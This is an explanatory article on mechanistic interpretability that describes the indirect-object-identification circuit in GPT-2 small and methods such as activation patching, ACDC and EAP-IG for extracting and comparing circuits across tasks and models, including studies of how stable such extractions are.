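# Methods for comparing circuits and attention heads across behaviours and language models

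## Attention heads, circuits and the levels at which they can be compared

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. In language models, they usually study one behaviour at a time, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. They represent the behaviour with a task, which consists of a set of prompts with correct answers and a score. They then search for the circuit, the small set of parts that accounts for the model's performance on that task. Researchers compare circuits to find out whether two behaviours in one model rely on the same parts, or whether two models produce the same behaviour in the same way.

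A catalogue of circuits can be shorter than a description of the whole model only if tasks share components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled every task in its own way, a circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than the full model does. The number of possible tasks is unlimited, while GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads, so a catalogue of entirely separate circuits would soon be longer than a description of the model.

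### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token enters as a vector that passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and an MLP block. The MLP block processes every token position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at each position as a residual stream, a running sum that every head and MLP block reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's sum into logits, one score for each possible next token.

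What a head does splits into two operations. Its query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, set how strongly position $i$ attends to each position $j$ at or before it:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Its value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, set what the head writes once it has attended:

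$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Two heads can attend to the same word and write different things about it. Each head also reads and writes only a small subspace of the residual stream, which lets many heads share the stream without interacting. When heads interact, the output of an earlier head enters a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition.

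An induction head depends on composition with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, the induction head raises the logit of B. At each position, the previous-token head writes information about the token before it, so the position of B contains information about A. When A recurs, the induction head's query matches that information and the head attends to B.

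*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The definition doesn't specify particular weights or layers, so it can be used to compare heads across any transformers. In the paper's training runs, the heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models acquired most of their in-context learning, meaning better prediction of tokens later in a text. Removing the heads eliminated almost all of that ability in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language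 Models* (2025) later tested the effect of removing induction heads on synthetic token sequences, using the removal of random other heads as a control. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads, while removing as many random other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above chance without its induction heads.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

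*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the circuit used as the running example here. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". The paper measured GPT-2 small's logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The mean across 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model and task, presumably because it counts any wrong token as a failure, not just the other name.

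A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads do roughly this. The steps for the sentence about Mary and John are given below, where head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

1. At "went", previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) write that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (chiefly 0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and write its position.
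3. Also at the second "John", induction heads (chiefly 5.5 and 6.9) match the trace at "went" and attend there. On random repeated text they would promote "went" as the next token; here their output serves as another pointer to the first "John".
4. At the final "to", four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John", pick up the pointer and write it where the name-mover heads' queries will read it.
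5. Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from "to" back to the names. The inhibition signal steers them off "John", so most of their attention falls on "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.
6. Negative name-mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names as well but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction and so limits the cost of confident mistakes.

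The remaining heads are eight backup name movers and three heads with less distinct versions of the duplicate-token and induction patterns. The circuit contains all three routes of composition. Previous-token heads act on the induction heads' keys, duplicate-token and induction heads act on the inhibition heads' values, and inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

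Attention patterns alone would not justify that account. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns without changing the predictions. The evidence has to come from changing a component and measuring the effect on the output.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as an experiment on two prompts that differ in some controlled respect. The researcher saves the activations from a run on one prompt, then overwrites a chosen component's output with the saved one during a run on the other prompt and records the change in the logits. For IOI, the clean prompt might be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Putting corrupted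 activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while putting clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the prompts. If the corrupted sentence keeps both names in place but makes Mary the giver, patching will find heads that encode which name is the indirect object. It will miss a head that only detects whether a name repeats, because a name repeats in both sentences.

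Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, which changes a head's effect on one chosen receiver and holds the other heads fixed. Starting at the logits, they found the name movers, then the heads that feed the name movers' queries, and so on back to the previous-token heads. They also patched the inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences to see what those heads transmit. The resulting logit difference was close to $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where each variable is 1 if the heads carry the original information about the repeated name's position or identity, and −1 if that information points to the other name. The repeated name's position therefore affects the logit difference more than its identity does. When both are inverted, the model gives the higher logit to the repeated name, "John".

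Ablation removes a component's contribution and needs no matched prompt. The researcher can set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary choice, and later components may rely on a typical non-zero value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a head is passing on a name but removes which name it is.

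Tests of necessity and sufficiency disagree more often than one might expect. Suppose a component fires only if two others both supply their inputs. Noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one restores nothing. If instead either input is enough, denoising just one restores the behaviour, but noising just one doesn't break it. GPT-2 small has roughly this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over the copying. From that test alone, one would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of a related mistake, which is that researchers often report a set of components as *the* mechanism because patching it shifts the output. The patch shows that intervening on that set is enough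 to shift the output, but other sets may work equally well.

To test a whole circuit, one ablates everything outside it. Write $F(M)$ for the full model's mean logit difference and $F(C)$ for the mean when only circuit $C$ is left intact. Faithfulness is then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\%$$

For the IOI circuit, the gap between the two is 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives a score of 87%. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLP blocks in this test, so the score describes how the heads perform with every MLP intact. A high score also does not mean that the list of heads is complete, since a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers scored about as well. The researchers then searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a difference between circuit and model, and found some that produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit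 difference.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used quite the same ablation method. Changing the method considerably changed the scores of fixed circuits, including the IOI circuit. The faithfulness threshold can also change which model appears to have the smaller circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness on IOI, while an adversarially trained model needed 1,000. To reach 90%, the standard model needed 4,000 and the adversarially trained model still needed 1,000. The paper argues that neither set of connections at 70% reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit,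 so the counts at that threshold don't measure circuit size.

### Which circuits to compare, and what would make them the same

Most studies compare two tasks in one model. Head 9.9 is then the same object with the same weights on both tasks, and researchers test whether both depend on it. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task about the colours of objects and found that most of the important heads overlapped.

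A comparison can also hold the model and the task fixed and vary the inputs. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, so that both names repeat. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. The inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". A circuit found on one set of templates may therefore not accurately describe what the model does on other sentences that a reader would call the same task.

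Two models compared on the same task may differ in seed (the random starting point of training), size, family or stage of training. Head numbers refer to the same units throughout one training run, but not across models trained from different seeds. Head 9.9 in one such model has no special relation to head 9.9 in the other, so researchers have to decide what counts as its counterpart.

Any of these comparisons can test whether the components, their functions or the algorithm are the same. These three levels are independent. For example, a toy circuit that reads "Mary, John, John" and returns the name that occurs once can be compared with three other circuits that each match it at exactly one level.

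| Circuit | Heads | What the heads do | Algorithm | In common with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 2 of model X | Head 1 marks repeated names; head 2 copies the name it attends to, and the mark repels its attention | Strike out the repeated name, return the other | – |
| Punctuation | 1 and 2 of model X | Head 1 detects a question word; head 2 promotes a question mark | End questions with a question mark | Components |
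| Repeated name | 4 and 6 of model Y | Head 4 marks repeated names; head 6 copies the name it attends to, and the mark attracts its attention | Return the repeated name | Function |
| Subtraction | 3 and 5 of model Z | Head 3 raises the logit of every name; head 5 lowers the logit of repeated names | Strike out the repeated name, return the other | Algorithm |

The induction heads of GPT-2 small copy on random text but supply a pointer in IOI, so a list of shared heads would show a match where the functions differ. Different components can also have similar functions, as with the four of the eight backup name movers that closely resemble the regular ones. Whether two circuits use the same algorithm also depends on how finely one describes the steps. The original circuit and the subtraction circuit both rule out the repeated name, but the original excludes it before copying, while the subtraction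 circuit cancels it in the logits. Under a finer description, these would be two algorithms.

The universality hypothesis, the usual reason for expecting circuits to recur, has the same ambiguity. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as one of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They studied image models, and their circuits were built from features (directions in the activity of a layer's neurons) rather than from attention heads. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture had been found in several vision networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. They thought the hypothesis was probably true. If it held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features.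 If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study a few socially important models one by one and hope that those stopped changing.

"Analogous" could refer to any of the three levels, and good performance by two models on the same task doesn't show that they are analogous at any of them. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* gives an example from numerical comparison, in models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen models shared a circuit in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal, whereas in other families the information emerged much earlier and was spread across many components.

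## Extracting circuits under matched conditions

Some differences between circuits come from the extraction process itself. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly extracted circuits for one copying task in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On average, two circuits extracted from equivalent sets of prompts shared only about 39% of their combined connections. A similar overlap between circuits for two different tasks would therefore be little evidence that the model performs those tasks differently.

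Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand. Most comparisons now use algorithms that score every connection in a model and keep the important ones. These algorithms have several settings, and changing any of them can change the circuit.

### Settings to hold fixed

The algorithms treat a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. An edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output from the residual stream. Pythia-410M, one of a family of open models of different sizes, has 408 heads and MLP blocks but 80,581 edges. A circuit can be a list of nodes or edges. A list of edges is more specific because it can keep a head's connection to one later head and cut its connections to all the others.

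The corrupted prompt limits which components patching can reveal, and it also partly determines what the task is. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corrupted IOI sentence replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name.

The ablation method also affects which edges a circuit includes. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are an "x". One edge in the model supplies only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge appears unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information,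 so the circuit has to include the edge. Each circuit is correct for the ablation used to find it. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation to find the parts that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find the parts that determine which name it outputs.

The IOI circuit's original faithfulness score of 87% rose or fell when the ablation method changed. Ablating individual edges instead of whole nodes raised the score substantially. Using activations from a corrupted prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which specified both edges and token positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the correct name a larger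 advantage than the full model did.

Even with a fixed ablation method, researchers have to decide how to average across prompts. When Miller and colleagues averaged per-prompt percentages instead of dividing one mean by the other, the score rose substantially, and some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. The score divides by the full model's effect, so it can become enormous on prompts where that effect is small, even if nothing is wrong with the circuit.

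Circuit size is harder to control. Using the same threshold for including an edge can produce circuits of different sizes for two tasks, and larger circuits tend to perform better and to overlap more by chance. If the circuits are instead given the same number of edges, one may reproduce its behaviour well and the other badly. Researchers can't generally match size, threshold and faithfulness at once, so they have to choose one to match and report the other two.

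### Removing edges one at a time: ACDC

Conmy and colleagues introduced the ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) algorithm in 2023. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, trying to remove one edge at a time. To test the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it gives $v$ the activation that $u$ produced on the corrupted prompt, while $u$ still sends its usual output along its other remaining edges.

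The algorithm then checks how much the prediction changed. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Let $C$ be the set of edges still in the circuit, $p_C$ the distribution over next tokens with only those edges intact, and $p$ the full model's distribution. ACDC removes edge $e$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p \,\|\, p_{C\setminus\{e\}}\right) - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p \,\|\, p_{C}\right) < \tau$$

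Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.001 and the current divergence is 0.200. An edge is removed if removing it raises the divergence to 0.2005, but kept if removing it raises the divergence to 0.203. Raising $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that is usually less faithful.

The threshold limits the change from each removal, but these changes can add up over thousands of removals. Makou and colleagues used thresholds of at most 0.002, yet the circuits they used to choose the thresholds ended with divergences of 0.24 to 0.50.

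The order of removal also affects the result. When two edges are interchangeable, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. A slight change in the prompts can alter the measured effects enough to reverse which edge it keeps. The circuits would then differ, although the model computes the answer in the same way.

### Estimating edge effects from gradients: EAP-IG

Testing every edge separately is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient of the score $M$ with respect to each edge's activation, which is the rate at which the score changes for small changes in the activation. EAP multiplies this gradient by the difference between the edge's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts.

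This is accurate only if the score changes at a constant rate between the two prompts. Suppose an edge's activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one. The score rises by 1 per unit of activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat, so the edge's true effect is 2. EAP estimates an effect of 0 using the gradient at the clean end, which is 0, and an effect of 4 using the gradient at the corrupted end, which is 1.

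EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The average of 0.5, multiplied by the difference of 4, gives the correct effect of 2. In general, let $x$ be the clean input, $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted input and $x^k = \tilde{x} + \frac{k}{K}(x - \tilde{x})$ a point between them, where the inputs are token embeddings. The score of edge $e$, whose activation is $a_e$, is

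$$S(e) = \big(a_e(x) - a_e(\tilde{x})\big)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}$$

Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. Then they commonly remove edges that no longer connect to anything. The method scores each edge separately, but the final circuit depends on cutting thousands of edges together. Mueller and colleagues point out that the separate effects may not predict the combined effect.

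Two variants change the calculation. EAP-IG gives each point on the path the same weight, even if the activation barely changes near some points and changes sharply near others. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over that step, $a_e(x^{k+1}) - a_e(x^k)$. When they extracted circuits from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did. Relevance patching (RelP) can replace the gradient in either EAP or EAP-IG with the result of a modified backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes this pass as treating some quantities as constants and some operations as if they left their inputs unchanged.

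### How much circuits vary when the task does not

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the estimates. In GPT-2 small, they calculated each edge's effect exactly, one prompt at a time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. An edge's importance therefore varies between prompts even when it is calculated exactly, and EAP's approximation adds further noise.

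They then extracted circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. To imitate repeated sampling, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. This index is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The Llama circuits varied more than those of GPT-2 small.

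The average rose to 0.790 with newly generated datasets and to 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. This may be because a dataset drawn with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of the originals, so it contains less information. The average for paraphrases also excludes subject-verb agreement. Wording may still matter, since Wu and colleagues found templates for the same task whose circuits shared almost no edges.

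Changing the settings had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on IOI. The IOI result is weaker evidence of instability because none of those circuits accounted for the behaviour well. They had only 3 to 12 edges and predicted a different token from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The greater-than result is more informative because six of the seven circuits predicted a different token on only about 20% of prompts.

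Unstable extraction does not prove that the model has several equally good circuits. Méloux and colleagues note that small samples and rough estimates could also produce the variation. But exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many circuits that fit equally well.

### Phantom specialization

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also do different things. They kept the task fixed and varied only word frequency. In the task, literal sequence copying, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten distractors. The five words then reappear, and the model must predict the target. The standard mechanism for this is an induction head working with a previous-token head.

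All the words in a sequence came from one of four frequency bands in Pythia's training data, or from a control set that sampled all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for length. In the corrupted prompts, random words from the same band replaced the second appearance of the five words.

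They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a threshold on the control set and applied it to all five conditions. They extracted three circuits per model in each condition, each from newly sampled sequences, for a total of 75. The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the sequences in every condition. The 70M model solved only 30% to 67%, so its circuits are harder to interpret. Removing a circuit's edges from its model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six.

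| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own band | Circuit accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

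Overlap is the Jaccard index over edges. It was higher within a band than between bands in every model, and the confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero. Word frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC keeps, but the differences were tiny compared with the variation between repeated extractions. In the 1.4B model, repeated extractions from a single band had an overlap of 0.385, only slightly higher than the overlap of about 0.37 between bands. A researcher who extracted one circuit per band would have seen only the between-band figure and might have concluded that rare and common words use largely separate circuits.

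On average, the circuits also worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. But in the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing a greater share of the common-word circuits' edges than the common-word circuits contained of theirs.

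To find what the circuits had in common, they counted how many of the five conditions led ACDC to select each edge. The edges selected in all five conditions recovered 71% of circuit accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. Those selected in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit accuracy in every model above 70M. Keeping only the edges common to every circuit therefore discards connections that the behaviour needs, presumably because ACDC picks different edges from among interchangeable ones.

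The researchers also measured whether a band's other edges help mainly on that band. They started from the edges common to all five conditions, added edges particular to one band's circuit, and compared the gains:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean gain in accuracy on the other bands}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the circuit's own band}}$$

A transfer efficiency near 1 means the added edges improve accuracy about equally on all bands. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own band and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest value was 81%, in the 70M model. In all five models, the own-band gain matches the full accuracy difference between the common edges and the complete circuit. This suggests that the added set contained every edge outside the common core, in which case the ratio is just another form of the ordinary transfer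 result.

In a more independent test that did not use the extracted circuits, Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with one from a sequence in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other sequence's target at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

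They use the term "phantom specialization" for this pattern, in which circuits look specialised but work interchangeably. A small own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained, but it disappeared under zero ablation, which they take as evidence that the original ablation method produced it. However, zero ablation left the circuits of the three largest models close to chance, where there was little advantage to detect. The models also settled on their predictions in later layers when the words were rare, an effect of frequency that the circuits did not capture.

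### Could the method have detected a real difference?

The result would mean little if the same tests always found circuits to be interchangeable, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token in each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

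Seven models learned both rules. The researchers ran the circuit tests on the six in which ablating attention heads damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, while ablating MLP blocks did the opposite. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Circuit size alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.141. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when the separation is this clear. A pretrained model that mixes two mechanisms within the same components would be a harder case.

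A smaller replication tested subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" after a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. In the three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency ranged from 94% to 99%, and the edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Other findings did not replicate. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four of the five models. Pythia-410M also had an own-band advantage of 1.9 percentage points that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

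The study covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input. For copying, the tests could reliably detect only own-band advantages larger than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC either kept an edge at all token positions or removed it at all of them. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, a circuit from one band will keep that edge everywhere and seem to transfer better than it should. The researchers did not look for specialisation in the features inside a component.

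### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit's score also depends on which connections stay intact during the test. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit and uses corrupted activations for all others. If a component has any outgoing edge in the circuit, source-level evaluation keeps all of its outgoing edges.

Accuracy can be much higher at the source level than at the edge level, because including one of a component's outgoing edges in the circuit can restore all the rest. A component in Pythia-1.4B has nearly 200 outgoing edges on average. Makou and colleagues compared the two evaluations on the edges that all five conditions selected. In the 1.4B model, these edges gave an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, which is the inflation of up to 85 percentage points that they report. In the 70M model, the inflation was 22 points.

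Those figures are for the common edges only. The complete circuits in the 1.4B model already reached 88% at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could not have added nearly as much. The inflation is most misleading for an incomplete circuit, because the test supplies the missing connections. A source-level test would also treat two circuits with exactly the same heads but very different edges as almost identical.

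Node-level scores aren't always higher than edge-level scores. When Miller and colleagues moved from nodes to edges on IOI, the score rose. They were measuring logit difference, which can be larger for a circuit than for the full model. Some of the extra connections in the node-level test may have worked against the correct name, so cutting them would increase the difference. Either way, scores from the two levels are not comparable, and a circuit specified as edges needs an edge-level test.

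### EAP-IG on MIB and at small circuit sizes

The choice between ACDC and EAP-IG would be easier if the evidence agreed. On MIB, the version of EAP-IG described above performed best on average. Mueller and colleagues tested extraction methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Their version of faithfulness subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from both halves of the ratio:

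$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the clean and corrupted prompts, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

They did not choose a single circuit size. Instead, they extracted circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges and measured the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

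$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, and CMD stands for circuit-model distance, so lower is better. On IOI, EAP-IG scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in the four models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits. Testing each edge exactly was not reliably better than EAP-IG. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, possibly because it took so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer prompts. Methods that selected whole nodes did poorly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

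Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC. In the four models with at least 160M parameters, EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC to recover about half of the full model's accuracy in these models. The researchers argue that ranking edges independently can select disconnected pieces that do not work as a circuit.

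The results are compatible because MIB's score gives very little weight to small circuits. The score averages over all sizes from 0% to 100%, and ACDC's circuits in those four models had only 2.8% to 12.3% of the edges. A method that recovered nothing below 3% of the edges and everything above would have a CMD of about 0.03, within the range EAP-IG achieved on IOI. The measures of success also differ, since MIB compares the logits of two answers, whereas the copying task required the correct word to rank first in the whole vocabulary. MIB also did not test ACDC, so it doesn't rank the two.

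Makou and colleagues' test is closer to how researchers would use the methods to compare sparse circuits, although it covers only one task and one model family. EAP-IG is still useful where ACDC would be too slow, provided the circuits are large enough to reproduce the behaviour. Researchers should not extract one circuit with ACDC and the other with EAP-IG. In the copying task, the two algorithms' circuits for the same condition overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60, and Li and Subramani found that circuits differed more between two extraction methods than between two tasks.

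Combining several extractions can reduce noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some of the most effective entries in a competition based on MIB combined several methods or removed components with unstable effects.

### A protocol for comparing two tasks

1. Use the same algorithm, score, ablation method and level of evaluation for both tasks, and make the templates and corrupted prompts as similar as the tasks allow. Choose the threshold on separate prompts, and report the size and faithfulness of every circuit.
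2. Extract each task's circuit at least three times from newly sampled prompts. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions for models with a billion parameters or more. With a faster method such as EAP-IG, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8.
3. For each task, keep the edges that appear in most of its extractions, such as two out of three. Then test the resulting circuit again, since edges that worked in separate circuits may not work together.
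4. Calculate the overlap between individual extractions, before any majority vote. Three extractions per task give six pairs within tasks and nine pairs between them. The evidence for a structural difference is the gap $\bar{J}_{\text{within}} - \bar{J}_{\text{between}}$, where $\bar{J}$ is the average Jaccard index. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this gap was about 0.02 for word frequency in the 1.4B model and 0.58 for the two rules in the small transformers.
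5. If the gap is clearly above zero, run each circuit on new prompts from the other task, with edge-level evaluation, before concluding that the tasks use different mechanisms.

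## Measuring the overlap between the circuits of two tasks

The simplest way to compare the circuits of two tasks is to count the components they share. The raw count is hard to interpret because it depends on the sizes of the circuits and the model. Two circuits that share ten heads are nearly identical if each has eleven, but mostly different if each has a hundred.

### Three measures of overlap

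The Jaccard index, already used to compare repeated extractions, corrects for the sizes of the circuits. A second measure is the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. For circuits $A$ and $B$,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Suppose circuit $A$ has 10 heads, circuit $B$ has 40, and $B$ contains all of $A$. The Jaccard index is only 0.25, but the share of the smaller circuit's heads that are also in the larger one is 1. This share shows that one circuit contains the other, but it can also be high just because the larger circuit takes up much of the model. It is therefore best to report both measures along with the circuit sizes.

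Both measures need a cut-off for which components belong to a circuit. Rank correlation does not. Researchers score every component's importance on both tasks, rank the components on each, and calculate

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of components. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

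Rank correlation gives the order of unimportant components as much weight as the order of important ones, and most components matter little for either task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) ran into this problem when comparing extraction methods in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which introduced EAP-IG. Across all edges, EAP's ranking correlated better with exact patching than EAP-IG's did, although EAP-IG generally found more faithful circuits and was better at ranking the 50 or so most important edges. To measure agreement at the top, they took the $n$ highest-ranked edges from each list and divided the number in common by $n$, for many values of $n$. The same calculation can compare the rankings for two tasks.

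### The overlap expected by chance

Two circuits drawn at random from a model with $N$ components would share $|A||B|/N$ components on average. Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution to test whether an observed overlap exceeds this. The probability of sharing exactly $k$ components is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{|B|}{k}\binom{N-|B|}{|A|-k}}{\binom{N}{|A|}}$$

and adding up the probabilities from the observed overlap upwards gives the p-value.

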